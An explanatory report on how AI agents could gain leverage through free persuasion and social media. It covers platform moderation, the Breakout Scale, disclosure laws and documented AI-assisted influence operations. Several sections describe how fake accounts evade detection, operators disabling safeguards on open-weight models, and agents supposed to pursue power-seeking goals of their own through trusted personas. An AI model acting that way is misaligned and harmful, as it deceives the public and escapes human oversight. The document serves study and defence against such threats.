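# Persuasion and online influence as sources of AI power that need no payment

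## What it means to gain power without paying anyone

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by operating software, such as a browser or a social media account. Most ways of getting things done cost money for staff, servers or advertising. Persuasion has long been an exception, and the internet has made publishing almost free. So an agent that cannot open a bank account may still be able to open a social media account, write posts, answer replies and hold private conversations. The question is how much leverage it could gain that way, where leverage means the ability to get people or institutions to do things they would not otherwise have done.

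Much of the evidence comes from the study of influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to shape opinion or decisions while hiding who is behind them. For example, an advertising firm might pose as forty local residents who all come out against a bridge in the same week. Governments and political movements ran such operations long before AI. In an AI-assisted operation, people set the aims and use AI for some of the work. In an autonomous operation, AI agents handle most stages, from opening accounts to posting, with little human input. An agent could also seek influence openly, under its own name. That would not be an influence operation, but the agent would face most of the same obstacles.

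### Capability and power

Power is what a system can bring about in the world, as distinct from capability, which is what it can do. A model on a disconnected computer might write an extremely moving letter and still have no power, because nobody would read it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) bases much of its case about AI risk on the distinction between capability and power. They break the common worry into two steps, in which rising capability gives AI systems more power and more power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising, so they consider how to intervene at each of these steps. They say that people who expect superintelligence are pessimistic about keeping very capable systems from acquiring power, and so focus on alignment, the attempt to make powerful systems act in line with human interests. Kapoor and Narayanan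 are more optimistic, and want to prevent greater capability from leading to greater power. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

Payment checks are the identity and fraud checks that a bank, card network or merchant applies before money moves. An AI agent has no passport, home address or legal personality, and becoming better at mathematics will not give it any of them. Without an account in its own name, it cannot lawfully rent a server or hire a contractor on its own behalf. This is the basis for the intuition that an agent without money has little power.

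The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026) that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to collaborate with someone, rather than from money. Donald Trump, in his example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate. Patel concludes that training AI systems to be good at tasks like coding does not by itself put them on the way to power. But his point is also a reason for concern, because an AI agent would not need a bank to gain people's trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists persuasion among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. An agent seeking power this way would first face platform moderation, meaning the checks a platform uses to admit, limit, label or remove accounts and content, and then the difficulty of getting anyone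 to listen.

### Two versions of the free route

In the strict version of this route, nobody pays for anything, including followers, advertising or staff time. The agent uses only free accounts, free publishing tools and its own labour. In the loose version, the operator doesn't pay the people it influences but may pay for accounts, staff or computing.

Somebody pays for the electricity every AI model uses, so no AI operates entirely without payment. An AI comes closest when it uses computing that is already running for another purpose, as an office assistant would if it pursued a side goal during its normal work.

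Payment checks apply only to the loose version, in which somebody has to satisfy a bank or a merchant. That usually requires a person with an identity document and leaves a record that investigators may find. An agent could also start in the strict version and move to the loose one, because a person it has won over can pay for things with their own card. Influence over one person with a bank account may therefore be as useful to an agent as having its own account.

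### Six steps that multiply

Between the sign-up page and a real-world result lie six steps, and an agent can fail at any of them.

1. Get an account. The platform has to admit it.
2. Keep the account. The platform can limit or remove it later.
3. Win an audience. What counts is reach, the number of real people who see a message, as distinct from the number of posts, fake followers or automated views. The usual sign of it is authentic engagement, meaning replies, shares and follows by real people outside the operation.
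4. Change beliefs. Experimenters measure a persuasion effect, the average change in a stated opinion or intention caused by a message or conversation, usually in percentage points.
5. Earn loyalty. A person who changed their mind after one exchange may never come back. A loyal one returns and extends the same trust to new subjects.
6. Obtain action. Somebody votes, writes a letter, hands over a document or makes a payment.

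Kapoor and Narayanan object when researchers conflate changing people's beliefs with getting them to act. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and they point out how little some tests require of participants. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study they discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others stood to give up a £20 bonus to charity. Neither result is much evidence of whether a model could persuade someone to risk their job.

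Suppose an agent wants a county council to postpone a vote on a quarry (all the numbers here are invented). It tries to register 400 accounts, and the platform allows 100. After a month, 40 are still up. Each reaches 50 people on average, with no overlap, so 2,000 residents have seen the case against the quarry. One in twenty, or 100 people, change their minds. Ten of those keep reading and come to trust the accounts. Three write to the council, and the councillors may or may not read their letters.

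Written out, the sum is

letters = accounts tried × share admitted × share that survive × people reached per account × share persuaded × share who become loyal × share who act

Halving any one term halves the number of letters, and a zero anywhere makes the total zero. If the 40 accounts have only each other as followers, their reach is zero, however well they write. Improving a single step can also raise the total only so far. An agent that persuaded all 2,000 readers, twenty times as many as before, would collect sixty letters instead of three if the later rates stayed the same. Becoming more persuasive could not raise that number further. The agent would need more readers, more loyalty or more willingness to act.

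Real campaigns are messier than this because the terms affect one another. Loyal followers share posts and enlarge the audience, but a large audience may attract moderators' attention. One reader can also matter much more than the average reader. If one of the ten loyal readers chairs the council, the agent may not need any letters.

### The Breakout Scale

Outside investigators know few of these rates for real operations. They can see posts and shares, but not what readers came to think. Wanless (2020) wrote in *On Disinformation* that the impact of influence operations remained hard to evaluate with any precision. Investigators usually use the Breakout Scale instead, which sorts operations into six categories by how far their content spreads beyond their own accounts. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), designed it for researchers who have just found an operation and do not know its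 aim. It uses only evidence that others can observe and verify from the moment of posting.

| Category | How far the operation gets |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform. |
| Two | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform. |
| Three | It spreads across several platforms and reaches several communities. |
| Four | It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it. |
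| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it. |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence. |

OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users generated short comments and cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy. Accounts on X posted the material, but most posts drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI rated the campaign Category One.

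A large volume of content does not by itself put an influence operation in a higher category. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Anthropic's model, Claude, to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 250 fake commenters on X helped to promote them. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two because it found no sign that the content had spread beyond the network's own activity.

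Anthropic gave a Category Four rating to a Russian state-aligned operation in the Central African Republic whose material aired daily on a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017, so the operation did not have to persuade a sceptical editor. The scale counts the broadcast whether the operator persuaded a station to air the material or paid for the transmitter, but an agent with no money could only use persuasion.

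The Breakout Scale measures how far an operation spreads, but not whether it changes minds. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents this as a convenience, since analysts can assess an operation without tracking the behaviour of the people it targets. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) shows the drawback: it compares six frameworks and lists no indicator of belief change for the Breakout Scale. EU DisinfoLab separates effective impact, meaning offline actions or shifts in attitude that follow from a false story, from potential impact, which analysts infer from digital traces such as reach and engagement. Categories One to Five concern potential impact. In terms of the six steps, they describe the audience an operation won, but not belief or loyalty.

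Even Category Six is an imperfect sign of leverage. A policy response counts even if it was not the one the operator wanted, and a call for violence counts even if nobody heeds it.

An operation can also matter a good deal and still score low on the scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works well for operations that seek virality but poorly for those that don't need wide exposure. The replacement it proposes would also cover individual conversations between people and AI systems, and the slow work of joining a community. An AI agent that befriended thirty officials by private message might never rate above Category One, even if someone noticed it. This gap is serious because an AI agent can hold many conversations at once. A low rating is therefore better evidence about public campaigns than about private ones.

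### Why the evidence comes from operations that people run

A persuasion experiment typically tests one or two steps in the chain, on participants who have agreed to give it their attention, whereas an influence operation has to complete every step despite real moderators and an often inattentive public. The people who run these operations now also use AI for much of the work that an agent would do for itself. Across the nine cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, Claude wrote and rewrote articles, created personas and built software to manage fake accounts. These operations are therefore the closest thing to a field trial of an influence-seeking agent, with two reservations.

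Companies can only report the operations they catch, and the ones they miss may be the ones that worked. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases, and says they are not typical. It sometimes bans accounts while the operators are still building the operation, before they have an audience, so the low reach reflects the timing of the ban as much as the method. Once content goes live, Anthropic can no longer follow it directly and relies on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting. Research depended on company data before AI-written propaganda existed. Wanless remarked on this in 2020, and Nimmo had access to Facebook data for his wider research. The record also lags behind the technology, since none of Anthropic's influence cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models.

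The other reservation is that human operators bring aims and money. Those behind Anthropic's nine cases were governments, state media, firms with paying clients, domestic political operators and an opposition movement in exile. They had clear goals, and many had staff, web hosting or a broadcaster. An agent acting alone would have no budget or broadcaster, and it would have to take its goal from its instructions or training and keep to it for months without anyone to correct it. The reports therefore probably overstate what an agent could do, especially in keeping accounts open and winning an audience.

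They may understate it elsewhere. An agent draws no salary, and one that had adopted a goal would not refuse its own orders the way Claude sometimes refused its users'. When the operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real individuals as militants so that the security forces would act against them, it refused, and he had to use anonymous sources instead.

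## How platforms admit, limit and remove automated accounts

An AI agent has to get past platform moderation to complete the first two of the six steps, getting an account and keeping it. The platform checks new users at sign-up, monitors how each account behaves and compares accounts with one another. If something looks wrong, it can show the account's posts to fewer people, label them or suspend the account, and the owner can usually appeal. At every stage the platform may miss a fake account or punish a real person, and the need to avoid punishing real people limits how strict it can be.

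### Sign-up checks

A platform knows very little about a new applicant. It can send a code to a phone number or email address, examine the device and internet connection, and set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Phone numbers are especially useful because most people have only one or two, so limiting the accounts per number makes it expensive to open a thousand. But the code proves only that somebody controls the number. Commercial services sell phone verification in bulk, and AI systems have become good at solving the puzzles.

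*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports tests of seven platforms, carried out in autumn 2025 for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. When the researchers tried to register accounts automatically, TikTok and YouTube did little to stop them. X and Instagram typically set puzzles, which made automated registration harder but did not prevent it. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts at once. The researchers could not automate registration on VKontakte, a Russian network that accepts new users only through its mobile app.

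A platform that turns away a real person loses the advertising income that person would have brought. It may never learn of the mistake, since the person has no account to complain from. Stricter checks also annoy everyone else who signs up. Platforms therefore have a reason to admit doubtful accounts and watch them.

### Behaviour and coordination

Once an account is active, the platform can look at when it posts, how fast it reacts, whom it follows and which devices it uses. Meta says in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that such signals catch fake accounts however convincing their AI-generated content is. Every influence operation described in the report used generative AI in some form, and Meta identified them through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. As with Anthropic's cases, though, the report covers only the operations that Meta caught.

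A platform has little to examine when an account does nothing. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be stored until they were old enough to look established. Other accounts behave too much like people to stand out. The analysis firm Cyabra, which contributed to the NATO study, found that newer fake accounts spend less time boosting one another and instead comment under posts by journalists and influencers, in words that fit the conversation. In *AB 410* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2024 study by Kristina Radivojevic and colleagues, who found that platforms neither detected nor removed accounts run by AI models.

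Mistakes at this stage affect people with unusual habits. A campaigner who posts eighty times on election day can look automated, and if the platform suspends her that afternoon, it may lose a user and attract bad publicity.

The platform can also compare accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that detectors look for activity so similar across accounts that independent people would be unlikely to produce it. If five people each posted once a day at a random moment, the chance of all five posting in the same minute would be about one in four trillion. But real people do not act independently. A football goal or a call to protest can make thousands of them post almost together. Mistaking a protest movement for a network of bots may be the most damaging error a platform can make, because it silences all the movement's members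 at once.

Schroeder and colleagues predict that groups of AI agents will vary their wording, timing and personas enough to escape detectors built for copy-and-paste bots. Meta has not yet seen attackers use agents extensively at scale, although it doubts that defenders will keep their advantage indefinitely. An agent with one account has no coordination to hide, but it has only that account's reach. Adding accounts may bring it more readers, but each one gives the platform another chance to notice that the accounts are connected.

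### Reduced visibility and labels

When the evidence is too weak for a suspension, a platform can leave the account in place and recommend its posts less. The agent's posts then reach fewer people, but its private messages still get through. The platform can easily reverse the decision, but until then a real user may lose an audience without knowing why. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platform moderation, requires platforms to give users reasons when they restrict the visibility of posts.

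A platform may label an account as automated or an image as AI-made and leave readers to decide how to treat it. To apply these labels, it relies on what the uploader declares, marks in the file or its own detectors. Uploaders can lie and files can lose their marks, so a missing label proves little. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm of agents and let users hide them, but they note that a swarm could feed the system false ratings. A wrong label can also discredit a real person, which gives opponents a reason to make false accusations.

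### Suspension and appeal

When deciding whether to suspend an account, a platform can use all these signals, along with reports from users and tips from outsiders. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for non-political posts, identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered them, and waited to see how many would disappear.

| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Bought engagement still up after four weeks |
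|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |

The average removal rate was 50%, up from 13% in 2024, but this average gives each platform equal weight and hides the gap between VKontakte and TikTok. The invented campaign against the quarry kept 40% of its accounts for a month, while in this test 18% of accounts on X and 96% on TikTok survived five weeks. Accounts that sell likes do crude, repetitive work, so an agent that ran each account like a person might well keep more of them. Deleting an account does not always undo its work. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of the fake engagement in place.

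User reports led to few removals. Five days after the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them, and X had removed 2.5%.

Account holders who appeal give the platform new evidence, which includes an explanation and sometimes an identity document or a video selfie. An AI agent can write a good explanation but has no face or identity document to show. Platforms make many mistakes, so they cannot simply ignore appeals. TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026 and reinstated 8.8 million of them, about one in 21, according to Khusoko (2026). Reviewing appeals takes staff time, and a platform that gives them too little time loses legitimate users.

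### What the removal totals mean

Meta acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth (Meta, 2026). TikTok removed 147.7 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 (Arab News, *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*, 2026) and more than 86 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Khusoko. X told British MPs in March 2026 that it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam (Cluley, *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year*, 2026).

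These totals are a poor measure of success because they rise whenever attackers try more often. One person with a script can add thousands of accounts that last only a minute. Meta's *Scam Protection Center* states that Facebook found 99.9% of the accounts it removed in the fourth quarter before any user reported them, but this figure excludes the accounts Facebook missed.

Meta estimates that, despite its removals, fake accounts still made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. Most of these accounts probably have nothing to do with influence operations. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes many fake accounts as financially motivated spam, and its definition also covers a personal profile for a pet.

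### Doppelgänger on X in October 2026

Doppelgänger is a Russian influence operation that the US Department of Justice attributes to the companies Social Design Agency and Structura, acting for the Russian presidential administration. In *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), the analysis firm Alethea describes a new campaign aimed at the US midterms, Israel's October election and France's 2027 presidential race. More than 50 seed accounts posing as Israelis and French voters published short posts in three synchronised waves between 7 and 9 October. More than 1,000 amplifier accounts then pushed these into busy, unrelated conversations by quote-posting them, or sharing them inside their own posts, which keyword searches miss. Alethea estimates that the amplifiers produced at least 150,000 quote-posts in the three days.

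X had admitted all these accounts. The seed accounts were a month old, and the operators had created most of the amplifiers in bulk on 5 October. Every amplifier that Alethea sampled had been created within the same eight and a half hours. Each amplifier posted only about once every 14 minutes, but together they posted about 80 times a minute. Checking any single account would have given X little evidence against it, but comparing the accounts would have revealed a shared schedule and hundreds of nearly identical blank profiles.

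X's suspensions removed about three-quarters of the quote-posts within days, leaving about 38,000 visible on the seed posts by 10 October. The seed posts drew little authentic engagement, which the suspensions may partly explain. The method was also weak, because each reply buried in someone else's conversation got very few views.

X's location labels did little to identify who was responsible. Most of the amplifiers had labels pointing to Turkey, but these labels reflect connection points, which users can mask. Alethea found no evidence of Turkish involvement and considers Turkish sponsorship highly unlikely, because the network also spread anti-Turkey content.

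The most durable part of the operation was outside X. Many of the posts linked to imitations of one Israeli and two French news sites. The operators had registered the three addresses in May 2025 and held them in reserve for 17 months. X could suspend accounts that linked to the sites but had no power over the sites, and Google had already indexed their articles.

### Moderation compared with payment checks

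| | Platform moderation | Payment check |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Light checks at sign-up, with most decisions after an account has posted | Main checks before money moves |
| Proof of identity | Usually a phone number or email address | Usually a legal name and an identity document when someone opens an account |
| Legal liability | Platforms have broad protection from liability for users' posts, though EU law requires the largest to reduce some risks | Banks face penalties if they fail to identify customers or breach sanctions |
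| Reversibility | A platform can restore an account, but cannot make readers forget a post | A bank can sometimes recall a payment, and a frozen balance still has an owner |
| Commercial interest | More accounts mean more activity to show advertisers | More customers bring fees, but fraud brings losses |
| Effect of one refusal elsewhere | Each platform decides for itself, with some exchange of tips | Sanctions lists and shared fraud databases carry refusals from one firm to another |

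On most of these points, platform moderation is easier to get past than a bank's checks. An AI agent with no person behind it cannot show a bank a passport, but it may pass a platform's phone check, and ready-made accounts sell for less than a euro.

Platforms also have mixed motives for removing fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues point out that these accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. According to PPC Land, the VAB, a trade body for video advertising, cites New York Times reporting that Meta lets advertisers collect between 8 and 32 strikes for financial fraud before it bans them. The VAB's members compete with Meta for advertising money, so it has an interest in stressing this. Platforms also have a commercial reason to be strict, because advertisers do not want to pay to reach bots.

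Payment checks can also be evaded. The NATO researchers paid the sellers of fake engagement in cryptocurrency, and Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could reliably trace only four of the ten payments. Meta removed a network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, that had spent about $21,400 on advertisements. Its operators had evidently managed to pay without revealing who they were. Payment checks are much better at stopping an agent acting alone than one with a human accomplice.

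Platforms can limit an operator's influence by removing its accounts, which immediately cuts off their audience. The Facebook pages of the France and Spain network had about 184,200 followers when Meta removed them, and the Instagram accounts of a network from Israel had about 248,000. Some of those followers may have been fake, since the Israeli operators ran automated accounts to boost their main ones. Even so, followers are harder to recover than money, because a customer whose bank account is frozen still has a claim to the balance, while the operator of a suspended account cannot move its followers elsewhere.

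An agent that has spent a year building one trusted persona loses nearly everything when its account is removed, while operators who use throwaway accounts lose little. Doppelgänger vanished from Meta's platforms in late January 2026 and returned in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary. Meta itself thinks that disruption displaces threats and rarely eliminates them. Moderation therefore does little to stop an operation from publishing, but it makes it fairly hard to build a lasting following on one platform.

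A ban on one service would be more effective if it carried over to others. Companies do share some information. Meta, for example, found one Russian network after reviewing material from OpenAI. In other cases, companies reach the same conclusion separately. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts linked to the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign that X appears to have suspended independently. OpenAI also banned the operators from ChatGPT, which adds a barrier outside social media. That barrier would not affect an agent running on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

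The US government has withdrawn from much of this exchange since 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign disinformation. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

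Supporters of the cuts argued that such units had encouraged platforms to censor Americans. But the units had access to information that platforms lacked. In 2020, for example, an FBI tip led Facebook to accounts promoting Peace Data, a fake news site linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The effect of the cuts is hard to measure because nobody can count undetected operations.

### Outside the large platforms

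An operation that loses its Facebook pages may still have followers on other platforms. At least four of the networks in Meta's report were also active on Telegram, a messaging app with public channels. Telegram sets its own rules, so a ban by Meta doesn't remove channels there. It also shows users fewer posts from accounts they don't follow than Facebook or TikTok does, so a new channel usually has to bring its audience from elsewhere.

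Decentralised networks divide the power to remove accounts. Mastodon consists of many independently run servers, and each administrator decides whom to admit. Nobody can expel an operator who runs their own server, but other servers can refuse to exchange posts with that server. Bluesky uses an open protocol on which others can build, although the company moderates its own app. It grew from just under 26 million to over 41 million accounts in 2025, according to heise online's *Bluesky*. Despite being decentralised, it removed a larger share of the fake accounts in the NATO test than Facebook did.

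A self-hosted website needs no platform's permission, but a domain name and a server usually cost money, so payment is again a barrier. Free hosting removes that barrier, but the host moderates the site. Authorities can also seize a domain, as the Department of Justice did with earlier Doppelgänger sites.

Email is the least restricted channel for private persuasion. Mail providers filter spam, and the largest ones require bulk senders to prove that they control the domain they write from. An agent that wrote a different letter to each of thirty officials would not count as a bulk sender, though it would still need to give them a reason to reply.

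### Disclosure rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of some AI systems and content, and has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed other parts of the Act but kept this date, as the law firm Cobalt (2026) explains. Only generative systems already on the market had a grace period, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to their output, according to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026).

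Companies that develop AI systems must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated content so that software can recognise it. Professional users must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

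The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the AI Act's transparency obligations to AI bots on social networks and to AI agents. The Commission reads these obligations as requiring an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. An agent pursuing a goal of its own would have nobody to name. The Commission also reads the Act as placing no labelling duty on platforms that merely spread AI content or on individuals who post deepfakes for purely personal reasons.

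The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation. The European Commission can fine platforms that fail to do so up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Act does not require users to prove that they are human.

California's bot law, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, has been in force since July 2019. It bans using a bot to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election. The ban applies on any public-facing website or app, according to the definition CalMatters reproduces, but the law places no duty on the platforms, as Akin Gump noted in *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). A bot that lobbied a county council about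 a quarry would probably fall outside the ban, since a council vote is not an election.

California's AB 410 would have required every bot to identify itself before any interaction. The state Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, but a Senate committee shelved it on 29 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI developers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio. According to Ungovr, the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and its duties for hosting platforms begin on 1 January 2027.

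All these rules work best on people who intend to obey them. A commercial agent that announces itself by default is less useful for deception, but an operator with an open-weight model can omit the announcement. To enforce the law against that operator, an authority must first find the account, which depends on the same signals that platforms use.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Platforms could instead ask people to prove that they are people. In 2024 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations proposed "personhood credentials". An issuer, such as a government office, would check that an applicant is a real person and does not already have a credential. The holder could use cryptography to prove to a platform that they have a valid credential, without revealing their name. Each platform would recognise a returning holder and could limit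 accounts per person, but two platforms could not tell that they were dealing with the same person. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to check that nobody enrols twice.

The EU is developing digital identity wallets, phone apps that hold official credentials. The Commission suggests that the wallets could also identify AI agents and record what each agent is authorized to do. This would help an honest agent show who sent it, but would do little about disguised agents unless platforms began to distrust accounts without credentials.

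If platforms limited each person to one account, the quarry campaign would need 400 people to run its 400 accounts. The limit would also shut out people who have no documents or refuse a scan, and dissidents may not trust an issuer to protect their anonymity. Stricter identity checks don't guarantee a neutral platform either. VKontakte requires advertisers to pass a government-run identity check and removed more fake accounts than any other network in the NATO test, yet bots there still promoted pro-Kremlin posts. A credential also shows only that a person obtained it, so someone can defeat the check by lending the credential to an agent, just as they could defeat a payment check by lending the agent a bank card.

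## What networks of fake accounts have reached

An account that survives moderation is of little use until real people see its posts. The cheapest way to reach them is to open new accounts, post regularly and hope that strangers follow. Governments, companies and activists have tried this with AI for several years, and most have attracted hardly anyone.

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, published in May 2024, described five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used the company's models to write comments, translate articles and debug code. Some generated replies to their own posts to make the posts look popular. None won much authentic engagement, and OpenAI rated none above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. In June 2025 Ben Nimmo, who designed the scale and was by then an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that operations had not generally gained more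 engagement by using AI.

### Four networks built with Claude

By 2026 the models wrote much better, and operators had built production lines around them. Four of the nine cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved networks that tried to build their own audiences.

| Operator | Size of the operation | Category |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites with 70 matching X accounts, more than 250 commenting accounts, at least 8,913 articles | Two |
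| Turkish technology company, working on Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories, turned into videos | Three |
| One person in Kenya | Posts in batches of exactly 50 | One |

The French agency, LKM Company, sold political coverage to anyone who paid. Its software used Claude to rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Each site published about 127 articles on average, under the names of invented journalists. The page about the Democratic Republic of Congo was the most popular in the first weeks, but many of the network's early followers on X were fake personas with ties to that country.

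Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an authentic audience. But the operators created most of the commenting accounts in June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least four months to find readers. That is a short time for a new publication to earn a reputation, but long enough for an appealing story to spread.

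The company behind the Malaysian platform, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, advertised it as a "military-grade" system for political operations. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Operators could use the profiles to judge what might please or annoy voters in each place, but not to put a message in front of them. A dashboard let operators choose how many artificial views each target would receive, and one request in support of the prime minister was for a million. Such views don't count as reach as defined here, though they might satisfy a client who wants to look popular and could in principle lead a platform to recommend a post to real users. The dashboard showed figures in the millions for one senior official's account, but these came from the seller's own software, and Anthropic could not verify them.

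In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in favour of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. A program asked Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions, and the known output amounts to about 100 batches. Other software helped turn these into videos and scheduled them on YouTube well in advance. The videos were aimed at rural supporters of the party who could not read well and were already inclined to believe the stories.

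The Bangladeshi operation received a higher rating than the French one because Anthropic found matching videos on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. It found no evidence that the content had reached anyone beyond those channels' audiences, and it could not identify all the channels. The Category Three rating therefore reflects where the videos appeared, and nobody outside the platforms knows how many people watched them. The same is true of an operation directed from the United Arab Emirates, which ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and also received a Category Three rating. Anthropic could not confirm the public attention or policy impact that a higher rating would require.

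The Kenyan operator supplied the topic, the arguments and the hashtags, and Claude turned them into posts that looked like spontaneous comments. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The campaign left no visible sign of reaching or influencing real people. Anthropic concluded that it did neither, though the company cannot see who reads a post. The operator used the same workflow to promote shops, which suggests that the political campaign was another marketing job.

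### Chinese networks and American data centres

Besides the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, OpenAI's June 2026 report covered a group of accounts that OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon". OpenAI traced it to people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans on X, argued that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills, and linked to genuine news reports about power prices. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity.

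The operators also used ChatGPT to write and edit their work reports, which let OpenAI see their plans. One report proposed building an audience on Facebook with both unpaid posts and paid advertisements. Even these professionals, who had staff and clients, did not plan to rely on free distribution alone. An AI agent that could not pay for advertisements could carry out only the unpaid part of their plan.

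The fake X accounts in the related network had few or no followers. Some claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data, and OpenAI found no sign that any genuine account with a large audience had repeated the claim. OpenAI was judging a campaign against itself. It had a commercial reason to draw attention to foreign critics of data centres, but also a reason to deny that the attack on its product had worked.

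Two months later X announced a much larger discovery. Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, reports that the company had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted in ways that could manipulate the debate over American AI and energy policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) reports that these 200 accounts had "thousands of followers". If the total was under 10,000, each account had fewer than 50 on average. Many Americans were already worried about electricity prices, so it would be very hard to show that 200 small accounts had changed the debate.

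### The move to autonomous operations

A person handled every batch of posts in the Kenyan case, while software did most of the repetitive work in Bangladesh. In another, more automated operation in Anthropic's report, people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, shared an AI agent that stored its instructions, approved sources and banned words in permanent files. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, although a committee still approved material.

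In September 2026 the New York Times reported that some operators had handed even more of the work to AI. Its investigation, republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had set hundreds of AI agents to open accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, fill them with posts and coordinate their messages. Unnamed US officials called this one of the first times that agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. They attributed the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to those countries' governments and traced two Israeli campaigns to private companies. These were autonomous operations in the sense used here, but people still chose the goals the agents pursued.

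The agents ran on open-weight models, and in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that might have made a model refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI can ban a customer and publish what the customer was doing, but no company sees the instructions given to a model on someone's private computer. These companies' reports supply most of the evidence so far, and they will cover a smaller share of the activity as more operators run open-weight models themselves.

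The best-documented of the four campaigns is also the most disputed. A US security official said that agents working for IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group, had created thousands of accounts that commented on Israel's coming election. In The Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek says instead that the company bought 10,000 existing accounts and gave agents control of them, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments had little success. He describes the project as defensive research and denies that his company runs influence campaigns.

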